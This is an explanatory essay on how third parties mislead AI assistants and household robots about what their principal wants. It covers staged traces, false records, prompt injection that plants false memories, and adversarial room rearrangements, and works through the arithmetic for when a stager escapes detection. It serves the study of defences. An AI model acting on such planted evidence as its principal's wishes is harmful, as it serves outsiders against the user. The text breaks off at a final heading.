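# How third parties can mislead an AI about what its principal wants

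## What it means to mislead an assistant about its principal

An AI assistant gets only some of its instructions in words. It infers the rest from what the person it works for does, records of what that person did earlier, and the state of the rooms and file systems they use. Anyone else who can shape that evidence can change what the assistant thinks the person wants, without giving it any instructions. For example, a guest stays for the weekend during a household robot's first week of service. The guest cooks and leaves the pans on the counter instead of putting them back in the cupboard. On Monday the robot finds the pans, concludes that the owner likes them there, and returns them to the counter every evening from then on.

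The owner is the robot's *principal*, the person on whose behalf it acts and whose preferences it tries to learn. The guest is a *third party*, meaning anyone other than the principal and the assistant who shapes the evidence that the assistant sees. The pans on the counter are a *trace*, a lasting feature of a place from which someone can infer a past action. A folder structure or a browsing history is also a trace. *Attribution* means deciding which person or process produced a piece of evidence, and here the robot wrongly attributed the guest's arrangement of the pans to the owner. If the guest had left the pans out to cause that mistake, it would have been *staging*. Research on honest error is quite useful for understanding deliberate deception because both can leave the same trace.

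Researchers have seriously proposed reading a room in this way. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of shoes lined up at an entrance. Because "someone put effort into arranging them that way", the robot should learn from the shoes something about what "we" want. Inferring what "we" want from what "someone" did is harmless in a house with one resident and no visitors. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), a robot infers a resident's preferences from a single look at her home. The paper likewise attributes all human effects on the scene to her, and mentions environments shaped by several people with different goals only as future work.

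### From behaviour to goals

The usual tool for this kind of learning is *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a *reward function*, which describes numerically how much an agent values each state or outcome, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. IRL instead starts from *demonstrations*, which are recorded sequences of states and actions, and searches for a reward function that would explain them.

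People do not always do what is best by their own lights, so the learner needs a model of how they err. The common choice is the Boltzmann model, which psychologists and economists use as well. A person picks an option $c$ from a set of options $C$ with probability

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

where $r(c)$ is the reward of the option and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses well. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows the person almost never misses the best option. Jeon and colleagues show that the same formula covers far more than demonstrations. A person who switches a robot off, for instance, has chosen "off" over letting it carry on, and that choice is evidence about the reward.

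Suppose the owner has two places for a pan, the counter and the cupboard, and that the liked place has reward 1 and the other 0. With $\beta = 3$ the owner puts the pan in the liked place about 95 times in 100. Bayes' rule then turns the behaviour into a belief about the goal:

$$P(r \mid c) \propto P(c \mid r, C)\, P(r)$$

$P(r)$ is what the robot believed beforehand. If the robot started out undecided, one pan on the counter makes it 95% confident that the owner likes counters. The *likelihood ratio*, how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other, is about 20.

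Jeon and colleagues combine signals of different kinds by multiplying their likelihoods, provided each signal is independent of the others once the reward is fixed. Under this rule, five pans on the counter, which a guest can put out in a minute, yield a ratio of about 3.3 million to one.

### A variable for the source

The calculation above contains an assumption that the notation hides, namely that the owner put the pans there. Written out for any piece of evidence $e$, it reads

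$$P(r \mid e) \propto P(r)\, P(e \mid r, \text{principal})$$

A more careful robot treats the source as one more thing it does not know. Let $q$ be the probability, before the robot looks, that a third party produced the evidence, and assume for simplicity that the third party would do the same whatever the principal wanted. Then

$$P(r \mid e) \propto P(r)\,\big[(1-q)\, P(e \mid r, \text{principal}) + q\, P(e \mid \text{third party})\big]$$

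With $q = 0$, the bracket reduces to the ordinary formula. With $q = 0.3$ and a guest who always leaves pans out, one pan on the counter raises the robot's confidence to 74% instead of 95%. If the robot assumes that one person put out all five pans, the likelihood ratio is about 2.8, so five pans are no stronger evidence than one. If it assumes that each pan's source was drawn separately, the ratio rises to about 200, because five separate intrusions seem unlikely. So besides a value for $q$, the robot needs an assumption about which pieces of evidence share an author. When a single third party would certainly have produced everything the robot sees, the ratio can never exceed $1/q$, however much that party adds.

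Sometimes nobody caused the change an assistant observes. For example, wind closes doors, and software rewrites files by itself. Shah and colleagues point out that a robot can hardly tell which features of its surroundings people made if it has no model of how those surroundings change on their own.

Researchers have added hidden variables to preference inference before, mostly to account for people's imperfections. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe someone who ends up at a donut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A model that ignores temptation infers that the person prefers donuts. Their model, which estimates temptation and preference together, gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020) reports a similar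 result for skill. In simulation, a wrong assumption about the demonstrator's expertise led to wrong estimates of their preferences, and estimating both together could recover preferences that clumsy users had failed to show.

Models less often include a variable for the demonstrator's identity. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019) noted in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* that IRL methods typically assumed all demonstrations came from a single behaviour or task. That assumption leaves little room for a second demonstrator. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) does include a variable for which of $m$ demonstrators produced each trajectory, but the learner receives the demonstrator's identity along with the data, and someone who stages evidence will not label it honestly.

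False evidence can therefore succeed in two ways. Either the assistant doesn't consider who produced the evidence, which amounts to fixing $q$ at zero, or it does and the third party gets it to reach the wrong answer. The third party does the latter by producing evidence that the assistant believes outsiders do not produce. $P(e \mid \text{third party})$ then comes out near zero, and the assistant attributes the evidence to the principal. For example, a guest who wants to mislead the assistant and knows that the owner always folds a towel over the pan handles would do the same. Language models seem prone to this kind of error. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that the models judge who is speaking largely by how a text sounds, even when a label gives its true source.

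### Four routes for false evidence

A third party can add false demonstrations. If the robot learns to cook from recordings of the owner, someone can slip recordings of another cook into the collection. The robot then learns from real cooking that someone other than the owner did.

A third party can mislead the robot without any recording by arranging a scene. The third party acts once, unobserved, and the robot then infers that the owner did the work. The pans are one example, and a stranger tidying a shared folder is another.

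Third parties can write false records to exploit the assistant's reliance on accounts of events it did not see, such as purchase logs, calendars and stored notes about the user. To interpret a record, the assistant must work out both who wrote it and who did what it describes, whereas a trace requires only one attribution. The assistant can get one right and the other wrong. For example, it may correctly identify a purchase log as coming from the owner's shopping account but miss that a visitor placed the orders.

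The remaining way to mislead an assistant is to change the conditions under which the principal acts, while leaving the principal's conduct genuine. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys the more expensive of two packets of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that thinks she considered both packets infers that she likes flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts. A principal's false beliefs can mislead an observer in the same way. In one case that Evans and colleagues analyse, a person may be heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it has closed, and an observer who assumes full knowledge will miss that explanation of the route. Neither paper involves an attacker, but a third party could easily create either situation. A shopkeeper can push the cheaper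 packet to the back of the shelf, and a rival can take down the closure notice on the noodle shop's door.

Such errors can be large. Freedman and colleagues simulated people choosing paths across a grid with patches of lava, and had a robot infer their rewards from a wrong list of the paths open to them. They measured regret, which is how much less reward the robot earned than it would have if it had inferred those rewards from a correct list. The median regret was zero in every condition. The mean was 0.23 when the robot's list contained all of the person's options plus some extra ones, including the best. It rose to 2.06, with a worst case near 25, when only the robot's list included the best option and the person also had options that the robot did not know about. For example, if a person picks the less bad of two poor paths and the robot compares it only with shorter paths through less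 lava, the robot concludes that the person likes long paths through lava. The experimenters drew these lists at random, so a third party who can choose the mismatch could pick one that causes more regret than the average.

A variable for who performed the action does not help against this route, because the robot can correctly identify the principal as the actor and still draw the wrong conclusion about what the principal wants. The robot would need to be unsure what options and beliefs the principal had and who had set them.

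### Commands, persuasion and dishonest principals

All four routes give the assistant false premises about what its principal wants. A planted command instead tells the assistant what to do and relies on the assistant obeying it. In *indirect prompt injection*, the best-known attack of this kind, an outsider hides text in a web page, email or file that the assistant will read while working.

Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) propose in *Beyond Instruction Override* that content counts as an injection, whatever its wording, if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to settle. This definition includes many false claims, but their measurements show why it still matters how an attack works. In 90 test cases, an outsider, such as a buyer in a refund dispute, tries to bring about one fixed harmful outcome by different means, such as stating the outcome as the goal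 or asserting a false fact about the order. A defence that detects and removes injected text cut the success rate of attacks on the goal to 2.4%, but attacks that misstated the meaning of an observation still succeeded 9.5% of the time, and those that misstated the current situation 12.1%. The false claims mostly concern matters such as refunds and permissions, and seldom the user's tastes, so the figures apply to preference inference only by analogy. The analogy seems fair, since a false statement about a user also need not look like an instruction.

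In practice, a command to the assistant often also creates a false record of what the user wants. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, many of them behind buttons labelled as a way to summarise a page. The prompts were commands to remember the company as a trusted source, and they leave a false record that the assistant afterwards treats as the user's own preference. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies the same combination in documents that make an assistant store, for example, a favourite drinks brand that the user never named.

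A third party that changes what the principal wants has not misled the assistant. If an advertisement persuades the owner to keep pans on the counter, a robot that infers this preference is right. The advertisement may still be objectionable, and Jeon and colleagues list influence on users' views among the things a recommender system should avoid. It is harder to tell changing the principal's wants from misleading the assistant when a third party alters the principal's circumstances. A rough test is whether the principal, told everything, would endorse the assistant's conclusion. If the shopper sees both packets of peanuts and takes the cheap one, her choice shows that the robot had misread her.

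Principals can also deceive their own assistants. An owner who tidies up only when the robot is watching gives it misleading evidence, but the robot correctly attributes that evidence to the owner, so better attribution would not help.

### What deception costs and what resistance costs

Whether an attack matters depends partly on its *cost to the third party*, meaning the time, money, access and risk of discovery involved in changing the assistant's belief. Work on poisoned learning systems usually writes this cost as a formula. In *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), it includes the size of each change to the learner's reward signal, plus a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for every step on which the learner fails to follow the behaviour that the attacker wants. Such a formula is convenient for proofs but omits the cost of getting access, which may be most of the total for someone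 who has to enter a kitchen and almost none of it for someone who runs a website. According to Microsoft, a third party only has to install a plugin to start using the promotional prompts.

The *side effects of resistance* are the ways a defence hampers honest use, such as slower learning, extra questions or lost function. An assistant that ignored all evidence would be impossible to mislead but useless, so a low rate of successful attacks means little by itself. Zhang and colleagues therefore score each run on whether the attack worked and whether the user's task succeeded.

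The pan example shows roughly how much doubt about the source slows the robot's learning. Suppose no guest ever comes, and the owner, who does like counters, leaves one pan out each day. A robot with $q = 0$ reaches 95% confidence after one day. If the robot doubts the source afresh each day, it needs three days with $q = 0.3$ and thirty-one with $q = 0.9$.

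## A household robot that reads preferences from an arranged room

The robot that found the pans on the counter drew its conclusion from one look at a kitchen. Shah and colleagues formalized this kind of inference in an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). They observe that people have usually lived in a home for some time before a robot arrives, so the home's state already reflects what they want. If a vase has stood unbroken in the middle of a busy room for a year, the residents have probably been walking around it. The paper calls the resident Alice, and the robot never sees her act.

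### From one state to a reward

RLSP treats the home as a sequence of *states*, each specifying where everything is. The robot first sees the home in state $s_0$. Alice started acting $T$ steps earlier, in state $s_{-T}$, and the states and actions from then until the robot's arrival form a *trajectory* $\tau$. Her reward for a state is a weighted sum of features that the designers choose in advance, such as the number of broken vases or of apples in a basket. The robot is given the features and has to find the weights $\theta$.

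For any given weights, the algorithm can work out how Alice would probably behave. It uses the Boltzmann model again, this time at every step: the more total reward Alice can expect from an action, the likelier she is to take it. The algorithm also needs the *dynamics* of the home, meaning the probability $\mathcal{T}$ that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. The probability of a whole trajectory is then

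$$p(\tau \mid \theta) = p(s_{-T}) \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t, \theta)\, \mathcal{T}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

where $\pi_t(a_t \mid s_t, \theta)$ is the probability that Alice takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$.

The robot sees only where the trajectory ended. It therefore adds up the probabilities of all the trajectories that could have ended there, and picks the weights that make the total as large as possible:

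$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta), \qquad \theta^* = \arg\max_\theta\, \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta)$$

The algorithm improves the weights gradually. In each round, it considers the pasts that fit the room, counts the more probable ones more heavily, and moves the weights towards values that would lead Alice to act as she does in those pasts. A prior that favours small weights keeps it from inferring too much from one state.

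The sum over pasts matters because the state of a room is evidence of Alice's preferences only if she could easily have left it in a different state. Suppose that half the convenient routes through a room run over a vase. If Alice doesn't care about vases, she would break it half the time, and if she does, she might break it one time in twenty. An intact vase is then 1.9 times as probable if she cares. If the vase stands in a corner where she never goes, it stays intact whatever she wants, so the ratio is 1.

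### Five small worlds

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in gridworlds, which are maps with so few squares that a computer can go through every possible past. In most of them, the robot's instruction leaves something out, and the robot adds the weights it has inferred to those of the instruction. They compared it with three other robots: one that follows the instruction literally, one that avoids changing the features of the first state, and one that avoids making other states harder to reach.

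In the first room, the robot has to reach a purple door, and a vase stands in the way. Alice has crossed the room without breaking the vase, so RLSP gives broken vases a negative weight and the robot goes around the vase. RLSP also gives carpets a small positive weight, only because most of the routes Alice could have taken cross them.

The second room adds a toy train that runs along a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. RLSP gives negative weights to broken vases and broken trains, but no weight to the train's changing position. The train moves by itself under the known dynamics, so no assumption about Alice's wishes makes its present position more probable. The robot that avoids all change doesn't account for this, and it immediately breaks the train to stop it moving.

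The apple world has three trees and a basket, and the robot gets no instruction. The basket was empty when Alice began and holds two apples when the robot arrives. RLSP infers that she wants apples in the basket, so the robot starts picking them. The other three robots don't, because neither an empty instruction nor a rule against change gives them a reason to.

In the battery world, the train stops unless someone gives it a new battery every ten steps. Alice had two batteries and has one left, and the train is running. RLSP infers both that she wants the train to run and that she dislikes having batteries, because the two explanations fit the scene almost equally well. The robot uses the remaining battery to keep the train going even when its instruction is only about the door. The other three robots fail when given that instruction.

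RLSP fails in the last room, where the vase is far from Alice's route but on the robot's. As with the vase in the corner, the fact that it is unbroken is no evidence of what she wants, and the robot walks into it. The robot does better here when it doesn't know where Alice started, because it then considers pasts in which she set out from the purple door and the vase would have been in her way. From these it learns to go around the vase.

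In the apple world, a robot that doesn't know the starting state infers a weaker preference for collecting apples, since one or both may have been in the basket before Alice did anything, but it still harvests them. A wrong guess about how long Alice had been acting does more damage. If the robot assumes she had 100 steps and collected only two apples, it concludes that she hardly cared about them. Its conclusions about what to avoid are more reliable, because a vase that has survived for longer is stronger evidence that someone was careful. In all of these tests, the robot may be uncertain how much Alice did, but it never considers that somebody else may have done it.

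### Staging the apple world

RLSP can attribute the toy train's movement to the environment, and so discount it, only because it has a model of how the environment behaves. In principle, the designers could add a visitor to that model as another process that moves objects. But the train stays on its track, and nobody has a comparable rule for how visitors move things.

Suppose Alice leaves her apples for the birds. Her neighbour is tired of fruit falling over his fence and wants the trees stripped, so he puts two apples in her basket while she is out. RLSP's only evidence is the state, so it will compute the same weights as if Alice had picked the apples herself, and the robot will harvest the trees. The neighbour needed only a few minutes and access to the garden.

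Shah and colleagues did not test this case, so this extension of their paper uses made-up probabilities to show the arithmetic. The robot starts out thinking it equally likely that Alice wants apples in the basket and that she doesn't care. The probability of finding apples there is 0.8 if she wants them there and 0.02 if she doesn't care, a likelihood ratio of 40. After seeing apples in the basket, a robot that trusts the scene believes with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.02), or 0.976, that she wants them there.

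A more cautious robot allows a 10% chance that a third party arranged the scene, and assumes that such a party would produce it with probability 0.9 whatever Alice wants. The ratio becomes

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.9}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.81}{0.108} = 7.5$$

and the belief falls to 0.882. Almost all of the change comes from the bottom of the fraction. An Alice who doesn't care would rarely fill a basket, so if she doesn't care and the apples are there anyway, the chance that someone else put them there is 83%.

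Clearer evidence about apples would not help the robot much. Imagine a scene that Alice would certainly leave if she wanted apples picked and could not possibly leave otherwise. The ratio would then be (0.9 + 0.09)/0.09, which is 11, and the belief could not exceed 0.917. In general, if $q$ is the chance that a third party arranged the scene and $s$ is the chance that such a party would produce it, the ratio can't exceed

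$$1 + \frac{1-q}{q\,s}$$

Alice's habits do not appear in this expression, so the robot must learn about visitors to raise the limit. If it has good reason to put the chance of a stager at 1% instead of 10%, the limit rises to 111.

### Why a fuller scene can prove less

Besides filling the basket, the neighbour might lean a ladder against a tree, stack crates by the door, lay out a picking pole and set empty jars on the bench. Suppose each of these five traces has the same probabilities as the apples did, 0.8 if Alice wants the fruit picked and 0.02 if she doesn't care, and that they are independent if she made them. The trusting robot multiplies five ratios of 40 and gets about 100 million to one.

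Whether the cautious robot does any better depends on how it imagines the stager. If it thinks that each trace had its own 10% chance of being staged, separately from the rest, it multiplies five ratios of 7.5 and gets about 23,700. If it thinks that one stager would have placed all five together with probability 0.9, it gets

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.8^5 + 0.1 \times 0.9}{0.9 \times 0.02^5 + 0.1 \times 0.9} \approx 4.3$$

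A single stager breaks the independence condition that Jeon and colleagues set for multiplying signals, because his one decision produces all five.

The four extra traces weaken the evidence here, lowering the ratio from 7.5 to 4.3, whereas the guest's four extra pans added almost nothing to the first. Even an Alice who loves picking apples would leave all five traces only about a third of the time, while the stager nearly always does. The robot's suspicion that someone staged the scene therefore rises from 20% when it sees only the basket to 38% when it sees all five traces. With ten such traces, the ratio would be about 2.

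A neighbour who understood this would leave out a trace. If the robot believes that stagers always set out the complete scene, four traces out of five look like Alice's work, and the ratio jumps to more than 500,000. He could do better still by copying her habits, placing each trace with probability 0.8, as she would if she wanted the apples picked. If the robot knows he would do this and has the right value for $q$, the ratio when it sees all five traces is 10, more than twice what a neighbour who always sets out the complete scene achieves.

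No cleverer reading of the room would expose him. Let $D(s)$ be any rule that looks at a state and gives the probability of raising an alarm. If the imitator produces every state exactly as often as an Alice who wants apples picked, then

$$\sum_s D(s)\, P(s \mid \text{imitator}) = \sum_s D(s)\, P(s \mid \text{Alice wants apples})$$

The left side is the share of staged rooms that the rule catches, and the right side is the share of honest rooms that it wrongly flags. A rule that catches 90% of the imitator's rooms also flags 90% of the rooms that such an Alice arranged herself. This is also true of a neural network trained on millions of photographs, because its output also depends only on the state. Observers who reason about a deceiver's plan can better estimate what he would leave behind, but if he would leave just what Alice would, looking at the room doesn't change the robot's odds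 on which of them arranged it.

Perfect imitation is hard. The neighbour has to know details such as how often Alice forgets the ladder, and a real stager will get some of them wrong. Each detail that the robot can see but the neighbour can't predict makes imitation harder. The robot can also look for evidence outside the scene. It might watch the garden for a week, check a record of who came through the gate, read labels that state where each item came from, or ask Alice.

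### The price of asking

Asking takes up Alice's time, so a robot that doubts everything would be a nuisance. Suppose that a wrong act loses 10 points, a question loses 1, a right act loses none, and Alice's answer settles the matter. The trusting robot estimates a 2.4% chance that it is wrong, so it expects to lose 0.24 points by acting. That is less than the 1 point it would lose by asking, so it picks the apples. The cautious robot expects to lose 1.18 points by acting, so it asks. With these penalties, a robot acts without asking only when its belief is above 0.9.

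| What the robot sees and assumes | Likelihood ratio | Belief | Expected loss from acting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trace, no stager | 40 | 0.976 | 0.24 | acts |
| One trace, 10% chance of a stager | 7.5 | 0.882 | 1.18 | asks |
| Five traces, one thorough stager | 4.3 | 0.810 | 1.90 | asks |
| Five traces, each staged separately | about 23,700 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 | acts |
| Five traces, one perfect imitator | 10 | 0.909 | 0.91 | acts |

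The perfect imitator gets the robot to act without asking, even though the robot has fully accounted for the possibility of him. The robot's choice is still correct, because full scenes of this kind are Alice's own work often enough that acting is better on average than asking. But a neighbour who cares only about this one garden still gets what he wanted.

With the single trace, asking reduces the average loss by only 0.18 if the 10% estimate is right. If nobody ever stages anything, asking results in a loss of 1, compared with 0.24 for acting, so an honest household loses an extra 0.76 each time the robot asks. The robot should start asking when the chance of a stager passes about 8%. Above about 12%, if a stager is still as likely as before to produce what the robot sees, it should ask however convincing the garden looks, because the limit on the ratio is then too low for any scene to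 raise its belief to 0.9.

Whether the robot should ask Alice depends on how bad a mistake would be as much as on how strongly it suspects staging. A robot that trusts the scene asks only when a wrong act would be more than 41 times as bad as asking a question, while the cautious robot asks when it would be more than 8.5 times as bad. Tidying a shelf wrongly will seldom reach either threshold, because Alice can put things back, but stripping a tree might. These calculations also treat the harm from an error as fixed, whereas a stager can choose the scene that would harm Alice most if the robot misread it.

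*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of comparison into a working procedure for assistants built on language models. The assistant keeps a small set of weighted guesses about what the user wants. For each question it might ask, it simulates the answers, updates the guesses, and estimates how good its next action would then be. It subtracts the effort of reading the question and writing the answer, and asks only if the result is higher than its estimate for acting straight away.

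They tested it on ADAPT, a benchmark in which an assistant plans cooking tasks for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Without any examples of earlier users, it satisfied 49.5% of new users' preferences. It nearly matched an assistant that always asks, while asking about an eleventh as many questions. The users were language models that answered from a fixed list of preferences, so the test is weak evidence of how much real people mind being questioned. Still, a robot may be able to get most of the benefit of asking with far fewer questions. In a separate question-answering test, where users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, the assistant relied on those corrections and asked fewer questions.

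Jeon and colleagues had proposed a different rule, under which the robot seeks whichever kind of feedback gives it the most information about the reward. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object to judging questions by information alone, since an answer can remove much uncertainty without changing what the assistant should do. In Alice's garden, asking "Did you put these apples here?" would identify the source, but asking "Shall I pick the apples?" settles the decision regardless of who put them there. The question about the source is more useful when many conclusions depend on the answer, for instance if the robot is about to infer a whole season's gardening from the same five traces.

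All of this depends on the robot being uncertain. If its model contains only Alice, it correctly calculates from that model that asking isn't worth the trouble, and it acts on the neighbour's apples as if they showed what Alice wants. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' procedure has the same weakness if someone else has shaped what the assistant takes to be the user's words, because it updates its guesses assuming that the user produced them.

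### Later methods

Later work has reformulated RLSP and applied it to more complex settings, but still with only one person in the model. Jeon and colleagues recast RLSP as a single choice, as if Alice had picked $s_0$ from all the states her home could be in. In this version, a state's appeal depends on the average reward of the trajectories that lead to it. This lets RLSP use the same formula as demonstrations and corrections, but the formula still assumes that the robot is trying to learn the reward of the person who made the choice. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the human may end up with a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

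The main practical obstacle is that nobody can list every possible past of a real home. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) addressed this with an algorithm called Deep RLSP, which trains neural networks to reconstruct a past from the present state. Given a state, one network predicts the action that came just before, and another predicts the state in which that action began. The algorithm repeats these predictions for a few steps to get a plausible past. From there, it simulates what a person with the current reward weights would do, and adjusts the weights until the backward and forward runs agree. If the room contains an intact vase and the current weights imply that Alice likes breaking vases, the vase stays whole in the backward run but is broken in the forward run, so the algorithm lowers the reward for broken vases.

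Deep RLSP recovered the right behaviour in every gridworld where the original had succeeded. The researchers then tested it on simulated bodies, using snapshots of a skilled controller to set their poses. From ten snapshots of a two-legged "cheetah" running forwards, the algorithm learned to run about half as well as a controller trained on the true reward. A much simpler method, which rewards resemblance to the snapshots, nearly matched Deep RLSP at running forwards and did far better at running backwards. But the simpler method failed to reproduce balancing on the front leg, which Deep RLSP learned fairly well from a single snapshot.

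The simpler method would be easier for a stager to fool, because it doesn't model how the state came about. Deep RLSP requires a past that leads to the staged scene, but any past that Alice could have lived through is enough. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes one agent shaped the environment, while in any realistic environment many people do so at once. They say a setting with several people will probably need new algorithms.

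### Household robots since 2025

Recent work on household robots uses richer evidence than a single state of the home. The model in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) combines earlier observations of the user arranging objects with the home's present arrangement to decide where new objects should go. The earlier observations give some protection, since a stager who only moves objects cannot change what the robot saw the user do. But the present arrangement is as open to staging as Alice's basket. In *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), a language model infers a preference from past behaviour that has no label saying what it shows. The prompt attributes the behaviour to the user, so the model does not have to infer whose it is.

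A robot could also check whether an arrangement makes sense. Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, describe people's arrangements by four reasons: an item fits the space, it is within easy reach, it belongs with related items, or it is where most people would expect it. A planner that used these reasons, weighted by participants' preferences, produced arrangements close to the participants' own. A random mess would score badly on all four, but pans left beside the stove would score well on at least two, so a third party could pass the check by planting a sensible-looking arrangement. The reasons may still help security because an owner can read them more easily than the inside of a neural network and might notice that the robot has misunderstood her preferences.

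Some of the research does cover other people. *EgoAsk* (2026), in its survey of earlier work, describes robots that learn who owns an object and use this to decide what they may do with it. Ownership is useful to know, but it doesn't show who arranged the room, because a guest can move the owner's pans. The survey also covers models that track where objects go over days and weeks. To mislead one of these, a stager would have to imitate a routine as well as a scene, which should take considerably more effort than one visit.

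When residents want different things, the system in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) weighs arguments for each of them and selects one preference, such as having the robot move slowly rather than fast. The robot could choose well between these preferences and still attribute one to the wrong person. *COMMET* (2025) deals with people who interfere with a robot's task by occupying a space it needs or trying to give it orders. It prompts a language model to choose the response the user would prefer, based on five earlier cases. It treats the other people as obstacles and assumes that the five cases accurately represent the user's preferences.

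As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have had a third party arrange a home to give a robot a false idea of its owner's preferences. *EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei et al., 2026) comes closest. Its adversary may move objects already in the scene before the robot starts work, but may not tamper with the robot's instruction, software or cameras. In one case, the adversary has rested something heavy on an object that the robot will remove when it clears a desk. Each of the 143 scenarios has a safe version, a trap, and a control in which the same objects have moved without creating a danger. Across seven robot-control models, the robot set off between 79% and 93% of the traps and caused harm in at most 1.4% of the controls. Tests on physical robots showed a similar pattern.

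The researchers used only layouts that five volunteers found plausible, so rearrangements that look ordinary can cause harm. But the robots had explicit instructions and the adversary wanted an accident, so the results do not show that a rearranged room can mislead a robot about what its principal wants. As a defence, Liu and colleagues trained a second model to predict the physical consequences of an action and block dangerous ones. This cut the traps' success rate by 76 percentage points on average, but it also lowered the most capable robot's success rate in safe scenes from 95.7% to 86.4%. A check of that kind would not block the neighbour's plan, because picking apples is safe.

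Experimenters could use the matched scenes to test staging by giving a robot the same kitchen in three conditions: as its owner left it, rearranged by a stranger to suggest a preference she doesn't have, and rearranged by a stranger at random. They could measure how far the robot's later choices drift from what the owner wants, and how many questions it asks her when the kitchen is as she left it.

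## People who plant crumbs and people who read them

People often infer from the state of a room what someone did there and why, and psychologists have measured how they do it. In the simplest experiments, someone has crossed a room and dropped crumbs without thinking about who might find them. In later experiments, the person dropping the crumbs wants to mislead whoever finds them.

In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger (2022) showed participants plans of a room laid out on a seven-by-seven grid, with a possible goal in each of three corners and up to three doors. Someone had walked from a door to a goal and left a pile of cookie crumbs on the way, without trying to mislead anyone. Participants used sliders to rate how likely each door and each goal was.

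The researchers compared the answers with a model that reconstructs the walk. For a door $d$, a goal $g$ and a scene $s$, it computes

$$P(d, g \mid s) \propto P(d, g) \sum_{t} P(s \mid t)\, P(t \mid d, g)$$

where $t$ runs over the possible paths. The last term favours efficient paths. The term $P(s \mid t)$ is zero if the path misses the crumbs, and otherwise one divided by the path's length, because the crumbs could have fallen anywhere along it. A path of five squares therefore explains a pile on one of those squares twice as well as a path of ten does. RLSP, the algorithm that read Alice's apples, adds up possible pasts in much the same way.

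Forty people judged 23 rooms, and their average answers correlated with the model's at 0.94. The correlation was only 0.49 for a rival model that used the number of doors and the distances from the crumbs to the doors and goals, even though the researchers had trained it on people's answers. In a second experiment, 40 participants drew the path they thought the person had taken. The doors and goals in their drawings correlated with the slider answers from the first experiment at 0.89, which supports the idea that people reconstruct the walk before they name a goal.

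In the third experiment, the most relevant to attribution, the rooms now had two piles of crumbs, and 40 participants judged whether one person or two had been in each room. Their answers correlated with the model's at 0.76, with a wide 95% interval of 0.43 to 0.91, and differed most from the model's when it only moderately favored one answer. So people can sometimes tell from crumbs alone that a second person must have been in a room. But the instructions said that everyone walked directly to a goal, whereas someone staging a scene would try to leave crumbs that one person could have dropped.

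Participants also knew that someone had been in the room, so the study did not test whether they would notice a trace unprompted. Noticing may be a separate skill. The paper cites field research in which vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for different predators, failed to infer from a python's tracks that the snake was in a nearby bush.

### Planning backwards from an observer's inference

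Cognitive scientists call this kind of inference from behaviour to goals *inverse planning*. Someone who knows that an observer reasons this way can start from the conclusion they want the observer to reach and search for actions that would lead to it. Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023) turned this into an algorithm for animators in *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*. In one of their examples, an actor playing a baby who wants a cupcake heads west, though that isn't the best route, because heading south would make viewers think the baby wants candy.

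In its simplest form, the algorithm picks

$$a^* = \arg\max_a P(\text{intended conclusion} \mid a)$$

where the probability is the one that a simulated viewer would assign after seeing action $a$. For a whole animation, it adds up the viewer's belief at every step, so the viewer should be convinced early and stay convinced.

The researchers tested this with short films of a robot and a piece of cheese moving around a kitchen. When the robot helped the cheese in the most efficient way, 6% of viewers on average said it was helping. When the algorithm chose the movements to look helpful, 73% did. When the robot hindered the cheese, the shares were 29% and 62%.

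Those films made a true fact easier to see, but the same method can create a false belief. In a second test, a hopping figure pulled a light box uphill with movements that the algorithm had chosen to make the box look heavy. Of the 35 participants, 95.7% judged this box heavier than an equally light one that the figure pulled normally, and 68.6% judged it heavier even than a box that weighed five times as much. This suggests that evidence designed for an observer can be more convincing than genuine evidence. A stager who knew how a robot infers preferences from a kitchen might arrange pans to suggest a preference for keeping them on the counter more clearly than the habits of an owner who does prefer that.

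The viewers didn't know that the figure could mime. The algorithm could also control things that a stager can't, such as whether the cheese's unreliable attempts to move succeeded. Chandra and colleagues had to penalize it for characters who acted irrationally and for luck that looked too good or too bad, since viewers might otherwise dismiss the film as contrived. A stager faces the same risk. Each kitchen film took under two minutes to compute on a 44-processor server, but this was a tiny world, and the researchers expect larger ones to need approximate methods.

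### A theft in a shared flat

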